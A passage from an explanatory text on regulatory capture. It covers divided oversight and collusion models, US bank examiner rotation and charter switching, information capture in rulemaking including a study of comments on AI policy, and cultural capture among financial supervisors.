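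De Chiara and Schwarz find that a complete ban on officials taking industry jobs is usually less efficient than a rule that depends on what the official reported. Officials who had produced evidence against a firm could take a job in the industry, while those who had reported nothing would have to wait. The prospect of an industry job would then still encourage officials to be strict, without rewarding them for staying silent. The rule would also penalize officials who investigated honestly and found nothing, so an agency might have to pay officials more to accept that risk.

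## Dividing oversight among several regulators

In Laffont and Tirole's model, only one official can prove that a firm's costs are low, so the firm needs to buy only that official's silence. A legislature can change this by dividing oversight among several regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that this can reduce the danger of capture even if none of the regulators cares about the public. A regulator who knows everything about a firm can sell it a larger favour than two regulators can when each knows only part and bargains with the firm separately.

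### Two regulators who each know a part

Suppose a firm has two secrets, cheap fuel and cheap labour. It earns a rent of $10 million if Congress discovers neither, $4 million if Congress discovers one, and nothing if Congress discovers both. As before, a dollar from the firm is worth 40 cents to a regulator. The firm would pay up to $10 million to silence a single regulator who can prove both facts. That bribe would be worth $4 million to her, so Congress has to offer her at least $4 million to report them.

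Now suppose one regulator investigates fuel and another investigates labour, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding the fuel costs is worth $6 million to the firm if the labour costs stay secret, but only $4 million if the labour costs come out. To be sure the firm will accept her price, the fuel regulator can ask for no more than $4 million, which is worth $1.6 million to her. The labour regulator is in the same position, so Congress can get both reports for about $3.2 million.

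Laffont and Martimort's result depends on regulators making only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A bolder regulator could ask for $6 million, since she can still report if the firm refuses. Success would be worth $2.4 million to her, so a reward of $1.6 million would not stop her from trying. If Congress raised each reward to $2.4 million, it would pay $4.8 million when both regulators reported, more than a single regulator would have cost.

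### Two regulators with the same evidence

The advantage of dividing oversight is easier to see when both regulators hold the same proof. Suppose again that keeping the proof secret is worth $10 million to the firm. With one regulator, the reward for reporting must exceed $4 million. With two, the firm gains nothing by silencing only one, because the other can still report.

Congress can therefore offer a single reward, which goes to a sole reporter or which the regulators share if both report. If the reward is $2 million, a regulator who expects her colleague to stay silent will want $5 million from the firm, since that is worth $2 million to her. Two silences would then cost the firm $10 million, its whole gain. A reward just over $2 million defeats the deal. More generally, with *n* regulators,

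*reward > k × V / n*

where *V* is the value of silence to the firm and *k* is what a dollar from the firm is worth to a regulator. With four regulators, the reward would only have to exceed $1 million.

A lower reward is useful because few agencies could pay a large one. But if raising a dollar in tax does 30 cents of damage, as before, cutting the reward by $2 million saves society only $600,000, and only when there is something to report. A second investigation could easily cost more than that.

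The smaller reward also fails if only one regulator finds the proof. Suppose the two investigate independently and each has an even chance of success. Both succeed a quarter of the time, and exactly one succeeds half the time. When only one has the proof, the firm can outbid a $2 million reward, so Congress learns the truth in only a quarter of cases. With a single regulator and a reward of just over $4 million, it would learn the truth in half. If Congress offers the larger reward to two regulators, it learns the truth in three-quarters of cases, but then the second regulator adds information without reducing the reward.

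### Regulators who collude or leave the work to each other

The two regulators might also collude with each other. Suppose the firm pays each of them $3 million to keep quiet, and each values that payment at $1.2 million. If both reported, each would get about $1 million. Either could do better by betraying the other, because a regulator who reports alone collects the full $2 million. But if the same two regulators handle a similar case every year, one who betrays the other gains $800,000 once and loses $200,000 in each later year. She will keep the bargain if a dollar next year is worth at least 80 cents to her today. Officials who work together for years may therefore be a weaker safeguard than officials who rarely meet.

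Free riding causes a different problem. Suppose a regulator would do the work of finding the proof only for $1.2 million. If both do the work and split the $2 million reward, each loses $200,000, so one of them has reason to leave it to the other. The one who investigates would make $800,000 by reporting, but she now holds the only proof, and the firm can offer her much more to hide it. Congress again relies on one regulator, with half the reward needed to make her report.

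### Conflicting incentives and honest mistakes

Economists use the term common agency for a situation in which several authorities separately set incentives for the same firm. Suppose a factory could spend $100,000 on a filter that would prevent $160,000 of harm. An environmental agency charges the factory 50 cents for each dollar of harm, so the filter would save it $80,000. A price regulator lets the factory keep 60 cents of every dollar it cuts from its costs, so paying for the filter would reduce its profit by $60,000. The factory buys the filter because the saving is larger than the lost profit.

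If the price regulator then lets the factory keep 90 cents of each dollar saved, the filter costs it $90,000 in profit, and it no longer buys one. The environmental agency would have to raise its charge to about 57 cents to get the factory to buy the filter again. Each agency may be doing its own job well, but a single regulator responsible for both prices and pollution would have considered the harm from pollution before changing the factory's incentive.

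Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999) models two regulators who set incentives for a firm one after the other. They leave the firm a smaller rent than a single regulator would, but they also make it less efficient. As with the weaker incentives in Laffont and Tirole's model, some loss of efficiency may be acceptable if it reduces capture. Martimort's own reason for having several regulators is that governments have a limited ability to commit to their promises.

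Division can also guard against honest mistakes. *Multiregulation and Development* (2013) suggests this as a possible reason why the US Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private parties can all contest a merger. Suppose each regulator would approve 20 percent of harmful mergers and block 10 percent of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The results then depend on whose approval a firm needs:

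| | Harmful mergers approved | Good mergers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 1% |

If both regulators must approve, a firm has to win over both. If either can approve, a second regulator makes capture easier because the firm needs only the more accommodating one.

### Examiners who took turns

American banking provides unusually good evidence on divided oversight. Most commercial banks hold a charter, or licence, from a state, and are supervised by both state and federal examiners. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same bank. Because the schedule determined whose turn it was, weak banks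 could not choose the more lenient examiner.

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention). The rating, called CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and lead regulators to order changes in its practices.

The 2013 version of the study covers 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades but only 45 percent of the upgrades. The gap was widest in management scores, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge.

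A supervisor quoted in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* objected that state and federal examiners constantly discuss their standards, so their examinations are less separate than the researchers assume. The objection is reasonable, but such discussions should make state and federal ratings more alike, so they don't explain the gap. Agarwal, Morais and Seru found that individual examiners also disagree, partly because a subjective judgement of management makes up, on average, half the weight in a rating. These differences don't explain the gap either, unless one side systematically employs the stricter examiners.

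The rotation itself seems to have made supervision more lenient. State and federal regulators had generally overseen these banks at the same time. Once they began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar banks outside the scheme, and they reported fewer bad loans. A bank supervised by both regulators at once has to satisfy the stricter one, but under rotation it faces that regulator only half the time.

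A bank was more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had been unusually strict about it compared with state examiners. When the gap between them was one standard deviation larger, severe distress was 40 percent more likely. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot establish cause without further assumptions, since a weak local economy could both make examiners more lenient and ruin banks.

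### Why were the state examiners more lenient?

Agarwal and colleagues reported in a 2012 working paper that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but in the 2013 version they found no support for corruption, including the revolving door. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter. However, the researchers also treated these moves as a sign of examiners' ability, so the benefits of ability could be hiding some favouritism.

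Local interests explain more of the gap. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment widened the gap by about 50 percent. When a state official closes a bank, people in her own community may lose jobs and loans, while a federal agency is responsible for the whole country. States that spent a smaller share of their supervisory budget on training were also more lenient. Leniency that comes from inexperience or a wish to protect local jobs would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture unless banks had deliberately brought it about.

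Leniency might be wise in a recession if strict examiners close banks that would have recovered. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) studied this question in *Supervising Failing Banks* by comparing banks due for a federal examination early in the 2007–2009 financial crisis with banks due for a state one. In a 2026 presentation, Correia and colleagues estimated that stricter early supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent. They also estimated that banks that failed did so about 432 days sooner and cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9 percent of the banks' assets.

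The cost estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 116 failures, and some of the saving may have come from closing healthier banks. Stricter supervision also reduced loan growth by 5.8 percentage points between 2008 and 2013, although Agarwal and colleagues had found no effect on lending over their longer period. Strict supervision therefore reduced the cost of failures but probably made credit harder to get during the crisis, and the researchers leave open whether the public gained overall.

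### Banks that chose their regulator

A bank could also escape a regulator altogether by switching charters, which did not require that regulator's approval. Nationally chartered banks answered to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, while state-chartered banks answered to their state and a different federal agency. The OCC relied almost entirely on fees from the banks it supervised, and most states charged fees too, so a strict regulator risked losing income.

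Some banks switched regulators just as their existing ones were becoming stricter. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, after the OCC had increased its scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had criticised a risky kind of mortgage. Colonial Bank, which the OCC had rated 2 in 2007, switched to a state charter in 2008 while the OCC was seeking to downgrade it. The bank failed in 2009.

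Such cases are suggestive, but a bank can have other reasons to switch. Rezende (2014) compared examinations from 1993 to 2012 in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter improved their rating at the next examination, compared with roughly two-thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, about a third of those that kept their charter improved, compared with half of those that switched.

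This difference could arise without favouritism, because regulators are supposed to accept only sound banks. Rezende therefore looked for switches with a cause unrelated to a bank's soundness. He used the fees each bank would pay under either charter based on its size alone. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank's assets reach $50 million, which gives banks of nearly the same size different incentives to switch.

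Using these fees, Rezende estimated that switching raised a bank's chance of a good rating (1 or 2) to almost 100 percent. Nearly nine in ten banks already had one, so weak banks had the most to gain. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched failed more often, which suggests that their new regulators had rated them too generously. The estimate is limited because he had to apply the states' 2013 fees to the whole period and studied only banks with assets of $20 million to $500 million, but it is much better evidence than the individual cases.

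Letting banks choose their regulator can also have benefits. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found signs that regulators specialise, and that banks changing their strategy can perform better by moving to a regulator that suits them. According to a law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed, small banks have moved to state charters since the crisis because state regulators are closer and easier to reach. These are good reasons to let a bank switch, but it can get these benefits without a better rating from its new regulator.

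### When division helps

Dividing oversight helps most when regulators can check each other's evidence without relying on each other's conclusions. Two banks that later failed show how this can go wrong. When Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006, the OCC rated it 2. The OCC needed more evidence from the previous regulators, since one of its officials later said that the agency had not known about steps they had taken to deal with the bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved to the OCC in 2007 with a rating of 2, and the OCC kept that rating when it should have trusted its own examiners, who had found significant weaknesses. After its first full examination, in June 2008, the OCC rated the bank 5.

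A firm should also be unable to escape an unfavourable finding by switching regulators. In 2009 American regulators said they expected a bank to keep its rating when it switched, and a 2010 law added further requirements and abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. Still, Wack reported in *Regulatory competition is hot again — and that’s worrisome* that federal and state regulators had started competing for banks again about a decade after the financial crisis.

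Finally, regulators need to gain more from reporting a problem than from overlooking it. Bank supervisors often faced the opposite incentive, because a bad rating could drive away a fee-paying bank or damage the local economy. Paying supervisors from a common fund would remove the concern about fees. To counter the concern about the local economy, Agarwal and colleagues recommend preset triggers that let a more distant regulator intervene, especially in bad times and at large banks, where they expect local officials to be most reluctant to act.

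## Control of the technical evidence regulators rely on

A second regulator adds little if both get their evidence from the firm. The firm knows its own products better than they do, and it can use that advantage by withholding evidence that nobody else has, selecting or producing research that favours it, or submitting more material than a regulator can process. All three are forms of information capture, but they need different remedies, because a regulator that lacks a firm's test results needs more information, while one with 10,000 pages of comments to answer may need less.

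### When silence is bad news

A firm can keep technical evidence from the regulator, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's model the regulator finds the evidence and hides it. The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that withholding evidence can fail even if no law requires disclosure. His argument assumes that the firm can hide a test result but not forge one, and that the regulator knows the firm has a result.

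Suppose a chemical's harm score in tests is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the regulator sets stricter controls the more harm she expects. If every firm stayed silent, she would expect the average, 50, so a firm with a score of 0 or 25 would publish it. Silence would then mean a score of 50, 75 or 100, which average 75, so a firm with a score of 50 would publish too. The average for the remaining firms would be 87.5, so a firm with a score of 75 would also publish, and the regulator could infer that any firm still silent has a score of 100.

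This reasoning fails if the regulator does not know whether the firm has any evidence, because silence may then mean only that nobody has run a test. The harm she should expect from a silent firm is

*((1 − q) × m + q × h × m′) / ((1 − q) + q × h)*

Here *q* is the chance that a firm has tested its chemical, *m* is the average harm of all chemicals, *h* is the share of results that firms would hide and *m′* is the average harm of those hidden results. In the example, firms behave as follows:

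| Chance that a firm has tested | Scores that firms hide | Harm expected from a silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None below 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 82 |
| 50% | 75 and 100 | 61 |
| 20% | 75 and 100 | 53 |

If half the firms have tested, the most dangerous chemical and every untested chemical get the controls appropriate to a score of 61, although the untested ones average only 50. The regulator is still right on average, so secrecy helps the makers of dangerous chemicals at the expense of firms that have run no tests. The industry as a whole gains only if she fails to treat silence as bad news. If she assumed a score of 50 for every silent firm, her average estimate would fall to 42.5.

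American courts have sometimes made it hard for agencies to count a firm's silence about a product's risks against it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a carcinogen. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, argued that the science was too uncertain to say at what level benzene became unsafe, but the Court still demanded substantial evidence for the agency's limit. In 1983 an appeals court overturned a ban on a type of formaldehyde insulation in homes and schools, on the ground that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required." An agency that has to prove harm cannot regulate a firm just for staying silent, so the firm has little reason to disclose a bad result. By contrast, a company cannot sell a new medicine unless it supplies evidence that the drug is safe.

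### Choosing among honest studies

A firm can also mislead a regulator with studies that contain no false statement. Suppose a study of a harmful chemical misses the harm 20 percent of the time, and a study of a harmless one finds no harm 90 percent of the time. The regulator initially thinks the chemical has a 50 percent chance of being harmful, and the firm sends her two studies that found no harm. If the firm ran only those two, the chance that the chemical is harmful is about 5 percent. If it ran ten and sent the two most favourable, the chance is about 38 percent, because there is a 62 percent chance that at least two of ten studies of a harmful chemical would miss the harm. The regulator can't interpret the two studies properly without knowing how many the firm ran.

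*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies suggesting that industries favour convenient evidence. Opponents of FDA tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on research that had not passed peer review or whose authors had conflicts of interest. In consultations on public health, food companies cited their own evidence more often than other commenters did. Neither pattern proves the research was wrong, and a company may cite its own work because nobody else has studied its product.

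### Why nothing penalises excess

Wagner uses the term "information capture" mainly for the third method, in which a party gains control over a rule by making the argument too burdensome for others to follow. She blames the American rulemaking procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. Levin (2025) notes that courts long treated the duty to respond to comments as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, until about a decade ago, when the Supreme Court described it as a procedural duty under the Act itself.

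A court may overturn a rule if the agency leaves a significant comment unanswered. In 1977 an appeals court overturned FDA requirements for processing whitefish, partly because the FDA had not answered an important technical comment. Companies also have reason to submit long comments, because they can usually challenge a rule in court only on points they raised during the comment period, and courts tend to disregard vague complaints. A careful lawyer will therefore raise every possible objection, in detail and with supporting documents.

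Nothing in the rulemaking procedure discourages long or overly technical submissions. Most readers can give up on a writer who buries the main point, but an agency has to keep reading. The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies to explain each rule in a "concise general statement", but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a rule because the explanation was too long or too technical. Courts have objected only when agencies wrote too little. Wagner calls this lack of any limit "filter failure".

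Suppose a company can spend $2,000 on an objection that has a 1 percent chance of winning a change worth $500,000. The expected gain is $5,000, so the company submits it. If the agency has to spend $6,000 on a reply, the combined cost is $8,000, which exceeds the expected gain. If the company also had to pay for the reply, it would submit the objection only if the chance of success were at least 1.6 percent.

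The agency also writes at length to protect itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically produces more than a hundred pages of responses even for a minor rule. As the record grows, environmental and consumer groups with small budgets drop out, and the agency loses the people most likely to point out which of the industry's objections are weak. Environmental groups can add to the pressure on the agency when they sue to enforce a legal deadline, because conceding many of the industry's points may be the quickest way to finish a rule.

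Wagner stresses that all this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and no company is trying to overwhelm them. Such cases would harm the public but would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent. Some companies may well intend to overwhelm regulators, however. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report research in which organized interests sent huge comments that seemed designed to "pack the record" for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information.

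### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for this imbalance in 90 EPA rules issued between 1994 and 2009 that limited toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke production. They chose the EPA partly because scholars generally considered it resistant to bribes, gifts and the revolving door.

On average, industry sent 81 percent of the comments on a proposed rule, and public interest groups sent 4 percent. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups on fewer than half. The difference was much larger before the EPA published its proposal, when the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups.

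Contacts before an agency proposes a rule matter because an agency that makes a major change after the proposal may have to invite comments again. A company official told Cary Coglianese about leading a nine-month effort to write a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave the EPA before the agency had really started work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact."

Frequent contact does not prove capture, though. The law required the EPA to set limits at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of existing plants, and the agency could hardly do that without asking companies how their plants worked. The records include another 86 written exchanges per rule that involved formal requests for information. The absence of environmental groups is more worrying than the frequent contact with industry, because the EPA may have settled the main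 questions before any of those groups saw a draft.

Wagner and colleagues also found that commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and that the EPA made changes after the comment period in response to about 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

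This suggests that industry comments had influence, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The EPA usually did not say whose comment had led to a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule. They counted changes without measuring their importance, and the students who classified the changes often disagreed, especially about those that favoured public interest groups. The EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected to make concessions.

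Rules that attracted more industry comments had more changes that weakened them, with a correlation of 0.56. But rules that attracted more comments from public interest groups also had more weakening changes. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the two kinds of comment increasing together. If so, a third factor, such as the complexity of the rule, could account for the industry correlation too.

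### Who supplies evidence on AI policy?

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence cited in public comments on AI. They collected comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files on proposed rules and requests for information) that had led to a government response. After removing short comments and mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. They then compared business comments with comments of the same length from other groups. In the table, a figure of 2 means that a group's comments had twice as many citations as business comments of the same length.

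| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |

*\* Not statistically different from business.*

Universities, government bodies and civil society groups all cited significantly more research in these dockets than companies did, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were trying to dominate the dockets with technical literature. Civil society groups also cited significantly more legal sources than companies, but the estimates for universities and government bodies are too imprecise to show a difference. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of information capture in AI policy.

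However, the comparison does not test Wagner's main concern, the total amount of material. The researchers held length constant and removed all attachments after the first, and the removed attachments could include research papers and other supporting documents. Longer comments cited more sources, and by the researchers' estimates, a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about the same number of citations. Trade associations, which often represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, so some of industry's evidence may be submitted by associations rather than by the companies themselves.

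The comments also leave out two of the most important channels. A company can explain its position in a private meeting, as the chemical and manufacturing companies did before the air pollution rules. It can also have internal test results that it keeps secret or describes without a citation. An AI developer that cites few papers may still know far more than the agency about what its models can do.

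The same data provide a limited test of whether companies favour their own research. About half of business comments cited something their own organization had produced, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, made 55 percent of all such citations. By Tran and colleagues' count, only 16 percent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities, although they write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. Research that has not been peer reviewed may be harder for an agency to check, although early release is normal in AI research.

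### Do comments change the rules?

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence had any effect, since many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) compares agencies' references to comments with changes in the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the references were not matched by a change responding to the comment. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy.

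This supports one part of Wagner's theory and weakens another. Agencies seem to spend a great deal of effort answering well-funded commenters, as she describes, but often they protect themselves legally without conceding anything. Still, the remaining third may include the changes a company cared about most. A company may be well satisfied if it loses nine arguments about reporting forms but wins one about the emissions limit.

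How often agencies make changes also depends on what the researcher counts. *When Will They Listen?* finds that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules. They agreed to more than half of the requests for clearer wording but to a significantly smaller share of substantive requests.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, examined individual obligations in EPA rules, such as deadlines and reporting duties. The agency revised 69 percent of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52 percent of the others. But among obligations within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. The overall gap may exist because some rules both attract more comments and need more revision. Most of the revised obligations had received no comments, so the agency must often have had other reasons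 to change them. Those reasons could include private contacts or second thoughts among its own staff.

### What the remedies would cost

Requiring firms to disclose all their test results is the obvious remedy for withheld evidence, but it may lead them to do less testing. In the earlier example, where half the firms have tested, a firm that can hide bad results gains by running a test, because it can then expect controls based on a score of 39 on average, instead of the 61 that the regulator assumes for firms that disclose nothing. If it had to publish every result, it would expect a score of 50 whether or not it tested, so it would have no reason to pay for a test. A duty to disclose therefore works best with a duty to test. Disclosure may also reveal trade secrets to competitors, although an agency can reduce this risk by letting its own scientists see the data without publishing them.

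A register that lists every study before it begins would help with selective evidence at fairly low cost, because the regulator could see, for example, that two favourable results came from ten attempts. A firm could still design a study that is unlikely to find harm. To prevent this, the agency could choose the laboratory and charge the firm for the work, but that would add delay and make testing more expensive for small firms. Random checks would cost less. If a firm gains $5 million by hiding a result and the agency checks one product in ten, a fine of more than $50 million would make hiding it unprofitable, provided that the check always finds the problem and the firm can afford to pay.

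Agencies also need staff who can understand the evidence they receive. These staff are expensive, and many will have worked for the industry or hope to do so later. They can also affect the quality of the evidence itself. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) presents a model in which an agency's own policy preferences let it induce an outside party to produce better information than an elected leader could obtain. For example, a firm might run a more careful test if it has to persuade a sceptical official. Expertise is less useful when firms conceal evidence, because even an excellent toxicologist cannot assess a test she does not know about.

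Limiting submissions is the most direct way to deal with excess material. An agency could set a maximum length, require a summary, or charge for very long comments. But companies could divide their material among several trade associations, and a strict limit might exclude the one document that shows a rule is mistaken. Courts would also have to accept the limit. Otherwise, they might strike down a rule because the agency ignored the excess pages.

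Wagner instead proposes that courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part in making the rule. This would give the agency a reason to keep the process simple enough for poorly funded groups to follow. But public interest groups commented on only 48 percent of the air pollution rules, so many of those rules would have received less deference. Less deference would also help an industry that wanted to overturn a rule, unless courts applied it only to lawsuits on behalf of the groups that had not taken part.

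She also proposes appointing advocates for groups that would otherwise be absent. The government would have to pay these advocates. It would also need to bring them in before publishing a proposed rule, because most of the discussions between the EPA and industry about toxic air pollution took place before the comment period.

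## Capture through shared beliefs, status and social ties

Even regulators with plenty of evidence must decide whose interpretation of it to trust. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that an industry can influence this decision without giving officials anything of value or having the better argument. In what he calls cultural capture, officials may adopt the industry's beliefs because they feel they belong to the same group, they look up to the industry, or they know its people. As Moss and Carpenter explain, a captured official comes to believe that she can best serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda.

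A bribed official might change sides for a larger bribe. Kwak thinks beliefs acquired through prestige or friendship are harder to change, because people struggle to tell where those beliefs came from.

### Identity, status and relationships

People favour members of their own group even when the group means very little. In one experiment that Kwak describes, participants in arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. Trainee officers in the Swiss army who had been randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than others.

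Bank regulators have some reason to see bankers as members of their own group. Many people work on both sides. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial agencies registered as lobbyists. Until Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, no federal agency had protecting financial consumers as its main task, so few people became bank regulators for that purpose. When staff of the new bureau visited one large bank, an employee of a bank regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had taken the employee for a visitor.

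Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, researchers chose some participants almost at random and called them "stars", supposedly for their scores in a trivia quiz. Other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Before 2008, finance had both wealth and academic prestige. Regulators had to choose between crude old rules, such as one that treated every mortgage as half as risky as a commercial loan, and statistical models that famous economists endorsed but some officials could not understand.

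Relationships matter because people care what those around them think. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could watch her from behind, but only if they often shared shifts. Industry representatives see regulators far more often than consumer groups do. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that over 90 percent of the agency's 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

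None of these experiments involved a regulator making a real decision. An official who has months to study a question and must defend her answer in writing may be harder to sway than a participant in a bargaining game. Kwak expects the three influences to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little time for it.

### Influence or persuasion?

If a regulator agrees with an industry only because it has the better argument, the same argument should have persuaded her whoever made it.

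| Channel | What we would see if it operated | What we would see if good arguments had persuaded her |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | She believes a former colleague more readily than a consumer advocate with the same evidence | She gives both the same answer |
| Status | Her confidence in the industry's claims falls after a scandal unrelated to them | She changes her mind only when the evidence changes |
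| Relationships | She is more lenient with firms whose staff she meets often | She treats similar firms alike, however well she knows them |

The comparison is fair only if the two sources have been equally reliable. A supervisor who has found one bank's figures accurate for ten years has good reason to trust that bank more than an unfamiliar source.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of cultural capture. The London School of Economics review, *Cultural capture among regulators*, found seven descriptions of it and ten proposed mechanisms in 39 studies. It groups them under five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Two of these match Kwak's channels, but status is not a separate concept. The review defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that bias regulators' beliefs and behaviour, align them with those of the firms they regulate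 and push other viewpoints aside.

This definition excludes an official whom the industry has persuaded on the merits, but applying it requires showing that an official's judgement was biased. The review proposes 33 behavioural indicators for studying the five concepts and clarifying how they relate to capture. That relationship is therefore still unsettled, and the number of studies is a poor guide to how much they have proved.

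### Dutch supervisors who used to work in finance

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure supervisors' identification with the financial sector directly. They surveyed supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority, asking how far they agreed with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and analysed 254 responses. About half of Dutch financial supervisors had come from the industry, and the average respondent had worked in it for 4.9 years.

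On a seven-point scale, supervisors scored an average of 3.2 for identification with the financial sector and 4.5 for identification with the supervisory profession. Those with longer careers in finance identified more with the sector, with an extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation) associated with a rise of 0.18 standard deviations in identification. Supervisors who identified more with the sector rated their own performance lower, by 0.17 for each standard deviation of identification.

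Multiplying the two effects gives the link from industry experience to performance through identification:

*0.18 × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03*

Supervisors with 6.4 more years in finance had performance ratings about 0.02 points lower on the seven-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny effect. It was larger, at −0.07 standard deviations, among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, and close to zero among those who identified strongly with it. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend that agencies strengthen supervisors' professional identity, for instance through training and professional associations.

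The study supports the first step of Kwak's argument better than the second. It gives reasonable evidence that former bankers feel closer to banking, but the researchers did not observe any decisions about banks. Supervisors rated their own performance by guessing what their boss would say. The questions covered whether they completed their duties, not how strict they were, so a lenient supervisor could score well. The simple correlation between identification with finance and performance was only −0.05, which could easily be chance. A clear negative relationship appeared only after the researchers controlled for other factors, including professional identification.

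Studies of actual decisions give mixed results. Veltrop and de Haan cite Cohen's finding that, between 1955 and 1974, members of the Federal Communications Commission who had worked in the industry supported it more often than other members did. But a president who wanted friendly commissioners might have chosen people from the industry. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) point out that former bankers may also bring expertise that improves supervision.

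Other researchers have used process tracing, which follows a decision step by step to check whether each event in a proposed explanation happened. *Mechanisms of regulatory capture* (2023) examined why regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx and did not restrict it more tightly. It found elements of cultural capture, information overload and the revolving door, but none amounted to strong capture. Heims (2025), in *The limits of regulatory capture*, studied the mis-selling in Britain of payment protection insurance, which was meant to cover loan repayments if a borrower lost their income. Capture could explain the regulator's approach only in combination with organizational blind spots and the regulator's concern for its reputation. Heims concludes that people invoke capture "too easily" to explain regulatory failure.

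### American bank regulators before 2008

In the two decades before the financial crisis, American regulators generally adopted the policies that banks wanted. They may have shared a belief that markets would correct themselves, they or their agencies may have stood to gain, or they may simply have been wrong. The decisions differ enough that no single explanation fits them all.

There is good evidence that the belief existed. Britain's Turner Review, quoted in *Biases in supervision* (2015), described a general belief that the new, more complex credit system had been made safe. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and the Fed's policy did not change. This fits Kwak's view that such beliefs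 are hard to dislodge, but officials may instead have considered Rajan's argument and honestly thought he was mistaken.

The belief had sources other than social ties. Academic finance seemed to support it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already favoured deregulation. Kwak also concedes that social pressures are always present, so they cannot by themselves explain why deregulation happened when it did. He suggests that these pressures grew stronger as financial products became more complex, lobbying increased and bankers' pay rose further above regulators'.

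Self-interest explains some regulators' decisions better than shared beliefs do. The Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made IndyMac look sounder than it was. Faith in markets explains this poorly, because someone who trusts investors to discipline banks should want investors to see accurate accounts. But the agency had a financial interest in the lenders it supervised, because it depended on their fees.

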